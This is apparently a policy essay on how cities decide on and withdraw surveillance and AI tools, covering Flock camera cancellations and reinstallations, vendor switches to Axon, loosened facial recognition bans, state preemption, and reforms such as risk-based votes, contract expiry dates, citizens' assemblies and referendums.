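Some cities had trouble getting rid of their Flock cameras even after a clear vote. The council in Plymouth, Minnesota, voted overwhelmingly on September 22, 2026 to end its Flock contract over data privacy (Kelley, 2026, *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*). Police suspended the city's accounts the next morning, told Flock, and later sent a formal letter. Police Chief Eric Fadden said he heard nothing from the company's corporate or legal staff for more than a week, so he had the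 cameras unplugged (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). On November 4, without Fadden's knowledge, a contractor working for Flock replaced one of the unplugged cameras because it was "broken" (Feder, 2026, *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*).

Feder is not a neutral reporter, because Plymouth police had wrongly stopped him and his wife three months before the vote after tracking their car with these cameras. But the main facts come from the police chief. Nobody has established whether the cameras recorded any plates between the vote and the day the chief had them unplugged, which he said he did "to be sure."

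In Dayton, Minnesota, the council voted in August to cancel its Flock contract. Police learned on September 17 of a Flock maintenance order, and the city told the company the next day not to carry it out. *Flock can't seem to take no for an answer* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Flock reinstalled two cameras anyway and put them into service. Residents spotted them, and police took them down. The city administrator said Flock took five days to acknowledge the cancellation and wanted 60 days to remove its equipment.

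Flock gave its fullest explanation for Grass Valley, California, where cameras also went back up after the city removed them. The company said the city took the cameras down before Flock had processed the cancellation, so an automated maintenance system treated them as failures and ordered replacements, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. WCBM's *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* reports that Flock acknowledged Plymouth's termination on October 5, about two weeks after the vote, and that a spokesperson said the company respected the city's decision and was working to remove the cameras.

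Flock's automated-system explanation is believable, because it matches the word "broken" in Plymouth and because Flock has also made the opposite mistake. In Lebanon, Ohio, it removed six cameras in error when the city had only paused its program, according to Crow's Nest's *Flock Safety removed six license plate…* (2026). The explanation is a weaker excuse in Dayton, where the city had told the company to stop, and weaker still in Plymouth, where the error came weeks after the one in Grass Valley. Flock's software reversed customers' decisions for two months, so the company did not treat the problem as urgent, whatever its intentions.

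These failures look uncommon. MIX 94.9's *17 Minnesota Cities That Have Now Pulled The Plug On Flock Cameras* counted 17 cities that had ended or paused their programs by late September, and reinstallations have been reported in two of them, Plymouth and Dayton. Other cities had no such trouble. South Portland, Maine, had its cameras down by June 22, according to *South Portland's Flock cameras have been removed* (Richie, 2026). Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since Dayton's came to light only because residents were watching the poles.

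Part of the difficulty is that Flock leases the cameras and still owns them after a city leaves. Rogelberg (2026) reports that officials in Dayton, Ohio (not the Minnesota city) suspended the program over immigration enforcement, and workers covered dozens of cameras with trash bags. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that police weren't sure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city didn't seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down.

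### The same cameras from another company

A cancellation probably loses its effect more often because the city switches to another vendor. Reno, Nevada, voted 5–2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement to replace Flock's license plate readers with Axon's, according to The Nevada Independent's *Flock is out in Reno* (2026). Cleveland's council negotiated a six-month Flock extension in July, but by November the mayor's administration was proposing Axon, which already supplied the city's police, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers* (2026). In Ferndale, Michigan, the police department credited residents' concerns when it announced the end of the Flock partnership, and said in the same announcement that it was evaluating other vendors (Ferndale Police Department, 2025).

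Whether the public lost in these cities depends on what people objected to. If they disliked Flock's national network or its record, a company with tighter controls could answer most of their complaints. The mayor of Columbia Heights, Minnesota, took that view when her city canceled. She told Sahan Journal that "we still do need a tool like this," and hoped for new technology that would prevent federal overreach. Switching vendors doesn't help people who objected to any camera that logs where everyone drives.

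Fresno had both kinds of opponent. At a town hall that week, some residents asked for policy protections while others wanted no plate readers at all, according to *As Fresno prepares to ditch Flock cameras, residents call for guardrails* (Morano, 2026). Councilmember Mike Karbassi said he would not take away a tool that helps solve violent crimes. The council agreed to keep the cameras off until it votes on an ordinance governing their use. That belongs under "conditions attached," but the order of events favors the police because the city has already committed to the cameras, so members will be under pressure to pass some ordinance, strong or weak.

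The Axon deal also covers more than cameras. It runs for five years, with an option for five more, and includes an AI product that will handle some non-emergency calls. After a year-long campaign against one AI system, the city bought several. Bundling makes it harder to oppose one part, because a member must either reject the whole package or persuade colleagues to split it.

Cancellation counts may also overstate how many places have given up plate readers, because a city that quit in August and signs with another vendor next spring could stay on the Institute for Justice's list. Nobody will know the true number for a year or two.

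### Facial recognition bans that loosened

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by their faces. In March 2024, about 54% of voters approved Proposition E, a measure from Mayor London Breed that let police try new surveillance tools for a year before submitting a policy. The city's voter guide said that cameras and drones installed under the measure could include facial recognition. Larsen helped fund the campaign. Because voters made the decision, it is hard to call it capture, even if one side had more money.

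The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in December 2020, then voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let police use it to investigate violent crimes, after a rise in killings. The new rules were written for cases in which an officer submits a picture of a suspect. In 2025, The Washington Post reported that since 2023 police had been getting live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras run by a nonprofit, Project NOLA. Its founder defended the cameras as a way to catch dangerous suspects. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025 to check whether they complied with the ordinance.

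Police can also get around a ban by asking another agency to run the search. The Post found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches at least five times since the ban, and Austin officers at least 13 times. No vote in either city had authorized this. Those numbers are small, so the bans probably stopped most searches.

Virginia lawmakers also reversed themselves. They effectively barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again, with rules, in 2022. Other bans have lasted, though they get less news coverage than reversals. Those that Boston and Portland, Oregon, adopted in 2020 were still in force when New Orleans loosened its own.

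A company's promise can be just as temporary. In 2019 Axon accepted its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 nine members of that board resigned over Axon's plan for drones armed with Tasers, and the company then paused the plan. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognize faces, a trial the company described as early field research. Fresno and Reno will need their own written limits, because Axon can change its limits during an eight-year contract.

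### Overruled from above

Preemption means that a higher level of government takes away a lower one's power to make its own rules. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, overrides local ordinances that regulate AI systems. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models blocks new local rules on catastrophic risks from them. Neither law forces a city to buy anything, so a city's decisions about its own purchases are safer from preemption than its rules about what others do. A Texas city council, for example, can cancel its license plate readers but probably can't tell a local hospital or landlord how to use AI.

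States can override some local decisions. A 2017 Texas law forbids cities to adopt policies that materially limit immigration enforcement. A council that kept its cameras but barred immigration searches could therefore face a lawsuit, while one that removed the cameras would have no data to withhold. States can also abolish local oversight bodies. Nashville voters created a police oversight board in 2018 with about 59% of the vote, and in 2023 Tennessee replaced such boards with weaker ones that cannot investigate officers themselves. State power can also help opponents of the cameras, as it did when the governors of Texas and Florida restricted Flock.

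Federal efforts to limit AI rules have mainly targeted state laws. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Trump's order also told officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and governments' own purchase and use of AI. Such a law would leave most of the decisions in Alder Creek in place, but it could override the proposed state rule on video analysis where that rule applied to private companies.

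Other agencies' systems can undo a local withdrawal without any change in the law. In Minnesota, 59 law enforcement agencies, including 11 sheriff's offices, have had Flock contracts, according to Sahan Journal. One of those sheriff's offices is in Ramsey County, which includes St. Paul, so a driver may leave a city with no Flock cameras and pass one a few minutes later. When St. Paul's mayor and police chief removed the city's cameras, they wanted a statewide standard, MPR News reports. Federal agencies may also have copies of older records, which switching off the cameras doesn't retrieve. According to the City of Berkeley, the Air Force was among the federal agencies with access to Mountain View's data through a nationwide setting that police said Flock had turned on without telling them.

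### Can opponents capture a meeting?

Organized residents can also push a process away from what most people want. The strongest evidence comes from the Massachusetts housing hearings, and data center hearings can probably be distorted in the same way.

The evidence is much weaker for plate readers, because the polls and the League City vote put the public on the same side as the crowds. Fresno's unanimous vote also shows that crowds don't always get what they want. According to McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, San Diego's final hearing drew commenters appearing as Luke Skywalker and Leia, but enough council members had already announced their positions to decide the vote.

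"Capture" also fits opponents less well than it fits a vendor, since a council's job isn't to keep residents in check. The word would fit if a rival company organized the crowd, or if an industry did so under residents' names, as critics suspect of the emails to Southern California's air quality board. A council could ask speakers who organized them, and should ask the police chief's supporters too.

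### Which local decisions last?

Most of the plate reader cancellations are less than six months old, so any ranking is partly a guess based on how the older cases went.

| Decision | What it takes to undo it |
| --- | --- |
| The council refuses to rezone land for a data center | A new vote, or a lawsuit |
| The council bans a whole technology by ordinance | A new ordinance, a ballot measure or a state law |
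| The council drops one vendor | A contract with another |
| The police chief lets a contract lapse | The next chief's signature, if the price is below the approval threshold |
| The council adopts a pause | Nothing, because it expires |

Refusals of new projects probably last longest, because nobody has to remove anything, but they can still be undone. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center in 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead.

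When a city already has the equipment, the wording of its decision matters a good deal. The council in Livingston Parish, Louisiana, voted unanimously to block new Flock cameras and similar devices, so a switch to Axon would not get around the vote, according to WBRZ's *Livingston Parish Council unanimously votes to prevent installation of new Flock cameras* (2026). New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed only a temporary shutdown, and its sponsor, Councilor Shane Burgo, says he wants regulation instead of a permanent ban (Lennon, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, 2026). In Westland, Michigan, the police chief let the contract expire without taking a renewal to the council, according to Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026). Residents there got the result they wanted, but no local rule stops the next chief from asking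 for cameras again.

New Orleans kept its ban on facial recognition for 19 months, until killings rose and the police asked for an exception. A plate reader ban that passed in the fall of 2026, amid news reports of officers stalking people, will probably face a similar request after the first murder that a camera might have helped solve.

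## Which changes would give the public more influence?

The public is most likely to gain influence from rules that determine what happens when officials are divided or do nothing. In October 2026, nine of the 15 members of the Los Angeles City Council voted to send a license plate reader pilot back for more safeguards, but the pilot went ahead because stopping it required ten votes. Required votes, expiry dates and limits on overruling a board can change results like that one. Written replies and citizens' assemblies can improve the advice officials get, but there is much less evidence that officials act on it.

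### Voting on risk instead of price

Many AI tools never go to a vote because they cost too little. The obvious fix is to require a vote on any tool above a certain level of risk, whatever its price. Los Angeles adopted a narrow version on July 14, 2026. Its Board of Police Commissioners, civilians whom the mayor appoints to set police policy, decided that new license plate reader contracts need public input and the board's approval, The Record reported.

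The rule came from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which recommended applying it even when no money changes hands. The inspector general had found that police were using 50 cameras on loan from Flock under a memo that lacked the city attorney's signature. Homeowners' associations had paid for another 49 through the police foundation. Officers also used Flock's software to search plate data from Axon cameras in about 1,500 police cars, and the department could not produce an agreement governing Flock's access to the data.

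The rule also covers every vendor, which matters because the problems were not limited to Flock. The 161 mistaken stolen-car alerts came from police-car cameras supplied by Axon and Motorola. The cameras had read the plates correctly, so the errors probably came from an outdated list of stolen cars, and changing camera companies would not fix that.

On September 22, the commission approved a free three-month pilot of Axon cameras on streetlights. A rule requiring votes only on contracts above a set price would not have covered the pilot. In a separate 3–0 vote, the commission approved a ten-year, $235 million Axon contract that includes plate readers for more than 1,600 patrol cars and software that drafts police reports, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026).

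Public input before those votes included an online listening session at 4 p.m. on a Thursday and another week for written comments (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, *Public Listening Session*, 2026). Police said they had tightened their rules on keeping and sharing data, so the process may have led to some restrictions. But the commission approved a decade-long contract ten weeks after the inspector general advised suspending new ones until the city reassessed its vendors.

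The pilot did not need the council's approval, so members who objected had to get the council to review it. The council voted 10–4 to do so (MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts*, 2026), and a committee then recommended vetoing the 30-camera plan (MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program*, 2026). Council member Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit of past searches, oversight of outside sharing and tighter limits on staff access. The motion to send the pilot back fell one vote short, 9–6 (MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA*, 2026).

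If the pilot had needed the council's approval, eight members would have had to vote yes, and only six were willing to let it proceed that day. Some of the nine might have relented when faced with a yes-or-no vote, but Soto-Martinez would have had much more bargaining power. A city that wants public input to matter should therefore prefer a rule that bars staff from using a tool until the council approves it over one that only allows the council to step in.

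The main drawback is the time it takes. The review delayed the Los Angeles pilot by five weeks. A council could manage ten extra votes a year on high-risk AI, but if it had to vote on every chatbot subscription, those items would probably be bundled together and go unread.

### Measuring risk: Canada's directive

A city that replaces price with risk needs a way to score risk. Canada's federal government has one in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and became mandatory for new systems in 2020. The directive covers software that makes or helps make official decisions about people, such as whether to approve a visa.

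Before using such a system, a department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk score, a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Earning at least 80% of the points for precautions lowers the risk score by 15%.

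Suppose Alder Creek borrowed the questionnaire and its gun-detection software scored 58%, which is level three. Enough precautions would lower the score below 50%, to level two, which doesn't require a human decision. This rewards careful departments, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate their precautions on a form they fill in themselves.

Departments must publish the results, which also helps residents learn about tools they often don't know exist. By 2025, departments had published only a few dozen assessments, while a federal register that Canada launched that November listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems don't make decisions about people, so the gap doesn't prove widespread evasion. But departments decide whether a tool needs an assessment. The immigration department said that Chinook, a program officers use to process visa applications in bulk, didn't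 need one because it didn't make decisions, but critics disagreed.

The directive does not give the public a vote or a comment period. A department earns points for consulting outsiders, but it can skip this and make up the points elsewhere. There is no well-known case of a department dropping a system because of what the public read in an assessment. The directive is therefore a better model for classifying systems than for giving the public influence. A city could add that influence by putting every system at level three or above to a vote.

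Inventories need something similar to be complete. A city's finance office could refuse to pay for software that isn't in the public inventory, and its technology office could block unlisted tools from the city's network. The second rule would also cover free tools, but not an employee's chatbot account on a personal phone.

### Renewal votes and expiry dates

Expiry dates on contracts and authorizations help the public influence tools a city already uses, because officials must either put the renewal on the agenda or lose the tool.

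A renewal vote guarantees a decision on whether to continue a program, but officials often choose to continue it. San Diego's annual review made it much easier for the council to end its plate reader program. California also requires councils to renew police authorization for military equipment. In Los Angeles, that law produced a vote on weapons such as tear gas, but an attempt to restrict them failed, according to Councilmember Soto-Martinez's office. LAist's *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* describes a similar result in Costa Mesa, where the council voted 6–1 in July to keep its Flock contract.

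An expiry date can also give the city more leverage. Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew with Flock because of concerns about who owned the data. Less than a week later, they were renegotiating for stronger privacy terms, Rogelberg (2026) reports. A city in the middle of a ten-year contract has less power to make such demands, so the length of the Axon deal may matter more than any of its privacy rules.

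Shorter contracts may cost more, because vendors often give discounts for long commitments. Reviews also take meeting time. San Diego's nearly six-hour session in December 2025 covered 54 police technologies, according to Figueroa's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025). That left under seven minutes for each. A council could review low-risk tools every three years and plate readers every year.

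### Making officials answer, or making advice binding

Officials can ignore a board without explaining why, and requiring them to reply in writing would address that. In 2020, California's state auditor advised Los Angeles police to add data safeguards to their plate reader contracts. Six years later, the inspector general found that some agreements still lacked them and others did not exist. A deadline for a public answer would at least have required someone to explain the delay.

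Since 2019, East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, has required its parliament and ministers to respond to each citizens' assembly's recommendations and justify any they reject. Officials replying to an AI board should do so before the vote and address each point separately, unlike the San Diego police, who made a blanket promise to "accept or consider" most of their board's advice.

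A duty to reply takes little effort to meet, but it doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision, as federal rulemaking shows. It is probably most useful when a board has found a specific defect, such as the liability cap in Berkeley's contract, because "we disagree" then looks like a weak response.

Binding power goes further, but its effect depends on who sits on the board. New York's school panel can refuse contracts and has done so. The Los Angeles Police Commission also has binding power, but it approved the Axon contract and the pilot. The elected council had less control than the appointed commission, and its May motion could only "request" that the commission refrain from new deals with Flock.

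A proposed ballot measure would have let the Los Angeles City Council make police policy. The council approved it 10–5, then voted 8–6 two weeks later to keep it off the November ballot. In *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes* (2026), Los Angeles Council District 13, which was on the losing side, blames a lobbying campaign by the police union.

With a fully binding board, nine appointed volunteers could block something that most residents want, and voters could not remove them. A middle option is to let the council overrule its board only by a two-thirds vote. San Diego's council voted 5–3 in December 2025 to keep its plate readers, against its board's advice. Under this rule, the nine-member council would have needed six votes, and the cameras would have lost their authorization about 11 months earlier than they did. The 6–3 approval in 2023 would still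 have passed. Members might vote differently under this rule, but it would block only narrow majorities.

### Recruiting speakers

Paying people to attend, or inviting those who rarely come, addresses the age, race and homeownership gaps among speakers, but the public may not be eager for it. *Who Should Make Decisions?* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 13,619 residents of 57 U.S. cities who should get priority to speak at a meeting about new housing.

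| Possible speaker | Share who chose them |
| --- | --- |
| Long-time homeowner in the neighborhood | 76.4% |
| Long-term renter in the neighborhood | 50.9% |
| Manager of the company that would build the project | 44.6% |
| Renter who arrived two years ago | 23.2% |
| Homeless person who would like to live there | 13.0% |
| Resident of a nearby city who hopes to move in | 10.2% |

Even renters most often chose to hear from long-time homeowners. The researchers told one group that people who speak at meetings are disproportionately white, male, older and homeowners. That raised the share who wanted to hear from at least one renter by 2.7 percentage points, from 61%, so publicizing the imbalance is unlikely to correct it. These answers concern housing, where people may think owners have the most at stake. They might choose differently for police cameras, which record renters and visitors as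 often as owners.

Recruitment also does little to correct the balance of opinion if clerks just add the recruits to the list of speakers. In the Alder Creek example, 40% of adults oppose the gun-detection software, but 40 of the 46 speakers do. If the city paid 20 randomly chosen residents to speak, about eight would be opposed and 12 in favor. Opponents would then make up 48 of the 66 speakers, or 73%, still far above 40%.

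The city would learn more by counting the 20 separately. Even then, there is about a one-in-eight chance that most of them would be opponents, because 20 is a small sample. The invitations would cost $2,000, at $100 each. A proper survey would measure opinion better, but people invited to the meeting can say things a survey doesn't ask about, such as how an officer treated them after a false alarm.

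### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly, called a citizens' jury when it is small, is a group chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. It can correct two failures of public comment, because its members resemble the public more closely than commenters do and have days to learn instead of three minutes to speak. Organizers have tried using such groups for AI in several places.

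| | Belgium, 2024 | Liverpool City Region, England, 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| Time in session | Three weekends | Four days | Four days |
| Selection | Random selection of Belgian citizens | Draw from replies to a mailing to 21,000 households | Weighted draw from 177 volunteers, after letters to 7,000 addresses |
| Result | Nine broad messages on AI in Europe | A charter of 11 principles | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office |
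| Official response | Public thanks, and a promise to pass the work to politicians | Health service and a regional government office signed | Universities organized it, so no government was running the process |

In Switzerland, a weighted lottery only partly corrected for who volunteered to join a citizens' assembly on AI. Of the 7,000 people who received letters, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those (about 2.5% of the 7,000) were willing and able to attend. Volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organizers weighted the draw to compensate, and the share with university-level education fell from 49.2% of volunteers to 37.5% of members. People well to the right politically made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of members.

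Liverpool is the best documented of the three. On behalf of the organizers, Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) interviewed members and watched the sessions for *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*. Members spent two days learning about AI and two days writing about 80 principles. The chair grouped these over lunch and cut them to about 40, then to 22, which the members ranked. The organizers then refined the resulting charter and invited members to comment. Members were proud of it, but the chair made the largest cuts, and a less scrupulous chair could have used that step to remove unwelcome ideas.

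After the four days, most members were more positive about AI, though their opinions were also more polarized. This might be because they had learned more, or because they heard from the health service, the regional authority and the university on the first day, before anyone presented the more controversial uses.

The charter's principles include transparency and oversight, but they don't replace legal duties, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025). Nobody owns the charter, so the signatories have to police themselves and each other. A regional cabinet member said officials had begun to use it, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter*. The best evidence of influence would be a project that changed because it broke one of the principles, but the evaluation ended too early to check for this.

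Belgium's panel had even less chance to change a decision, because European negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act 11 weeks before the panel first met. The Belgian government, which organized the panel, acknowledged a gap between the law and the members' concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, according to Press Club Brussels Europe. Belgium's prime minister told members that their conclusions "can feed into" EU policies (Belgian presidency of the EU, *Citizen's panel on AI issues*). Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by a firm that helped run the panel, describes the nine messages as a general direction rather than specific measures to carry out immediately, so officials could agree with them without changing anything.

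All three assemblies considered AI as a whole, but a narrower question would probably give members more influence. Alder Creek could ask 24 residents whether to buy the gun-detection software, how many false alarms would be too many and how long to keep the video. The council could then compare its contract with their answers line by line. If it adopted East Belgium's rule, it would also have to explain any differences.

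Governments have been slow to hold more citizens' assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended one in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland would be a good place to try, because its assembly on abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

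### Referendums

A referendum counts every voter once, so a small group can't dominate it the way it can dominate a hearing. League City's vote on plate readers worked partly because the council pledged beforehand to follow the result. Adding a question to an already scheduled election costs a city fairly little.

But officials often decide what goes on the ballot. The Los Angeles council could keep its police measure away from voters, whereas residents of York, Maine, got their vote by petition. Campaign money can matter more in a ballot vote than at a hearing, and voters can also loosen rules, as San Francisco's did in 2024.

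A ballot can also offer more choices than League City's yes-or-no question. Alder Creek could let voters rank three options: keep the plate readers as they are, keep them with a 48-hour deletion limit, or remove them. But voters can't decide on dozens of AI contracts a year, so referendums suit a few contested tools that ordinary people encounter, such as cameras. They are a poor way to choose which company summarizes building permits.

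### Participation as cover

Officials can hold any of these events after making a decision and then cite it as proof of public support. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They argue that asking people for input is different from sharing power with them, and that a short consultation can take people's time and ideas while leaving the organization in control.

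Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, make a similar charge about the Belgian panel, which they observed in person. The organizers assumed in their questions that AI would keep developing, so the panel's scope did not include whether it should. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. When members seemed too negative in the early sessions, the organizers changed the mix of experts to "re-balance" the discussion. A moderator also cut off a member who raised Israel's military use of AI.

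The most damaging detail is that the organizers changed the experts, and so the evidence, because they disliked the reaction to it. Still, the two researchers can't show what the panel would have concluded with the original experts, and its members may have called for investment in AI simply because they wanted it. They also raised concerns that the AI Act had not addressed, which a pure publicity exercise would probably have avoided.

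Cities can make this abuse harder by holding the assembly before negotiating a contract, letting critics choose some of the experts, including "don't buy it" among the options, and publishing a draft decision before the assembly meets. Anyone can then compare the draft with the final decision. If nothing changes across several rounds, residents will have good evidence that the process is a formality and can stop attending.

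### Delay, expertise and small towns

Extra votes and reviews also give a determined minority more chances to block a tool. The record on housing makes this a serious worry, and delay can hurt people who want the tool. In Los Angeles, council member Traci Park argued that police needed the streetlight cameras because they were short of officers. Deadlines, such as San Diego's 90-day limit on its board's review, reduce this harm, and a two-thirds override still lets a large majority win. But some delay is worth accepting for tools that are hard to withdraw, because the council has the most choice before the first camera is installed.

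Critics of assemblies also object that a few dozen people without a mandate should not replace elected representatives. An organizer of the Belgian panel replied that it was not meant to replace legislators, according to Democracy Technologies. That answers the objection only by giving the panel little power. A better compromise is to let a panel make proposals and have an elected council decide on them and publicly explain its decisions.

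Lay members struggle with technical detail. In Liverpool, the discussion stayed general and did not separate software that finds patterns from software that generates text, and some members worried they had missed problems that would only appear later. But many decisions about AI depend on values once someone has supplied the numbers. Suppose engineers estimate that the gun-detection software would raise 30 alarms a month in Alder Creek, 29 of them false. Residents can judge whether finding one gun is worth sending armed officers to 29 mistaken calls without understanding neural networks, but they need someone independent of the vendor to produce the estimate.

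Small governments have the strongest objection to these changes, because a town with one clerk can't write impact assessments, staff a board and hold an assembly. Even a city as large as San Diego fell years behind in reviewing its tools. A town could start with the cheapest changes, such as a one-page public list of its AI tools, contracts of no more than two years, and a council vote on anything that identifies people or influences who gets a service. Towns already copy each other's contracts and could copy assessments too. A state could also evaluate a popular product once and publish the result, so that each town would only have to consider its own cameras and rules.

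### Decisions no local body controls

Most of these reforms work by requiring a public body's approval, so they don't apply to the release of a new AI model, which no council votes on. Alder Creek can't make a developer in another state renew its permission to sell a model, and a local referendum on the release would be symbolic.

A city controls its own use of AI. Its contracts can require vendors to give notice before switching to a new model, and let the city cancel without penalty if it objects. One city's refusal has little effect on a large developer, but states that buy together could set conditions a company would take seriously. This leverage disappears when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, since residents and businesses can use it whatever the city decides.

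Assessments, duties to reply and assemblies could work above the local level, because they don't depend on a local contract. A law could make a developer publish its safety tests before a release, accept comments for 30 days and answer the significant ones. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models already requires some disclosure, but gives the public no formal chance to comment before a release. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent UK-wide assembly on AI. The assembly's influence would depend on whether the government had the power to act on its advice and a duty to respond.

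Companies have also run their own consultations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. That gave the public a say in how a model behaves, which no city council could have offered. But the company chose the question and could ignore the answers, and participants had no say in whether to release the model.
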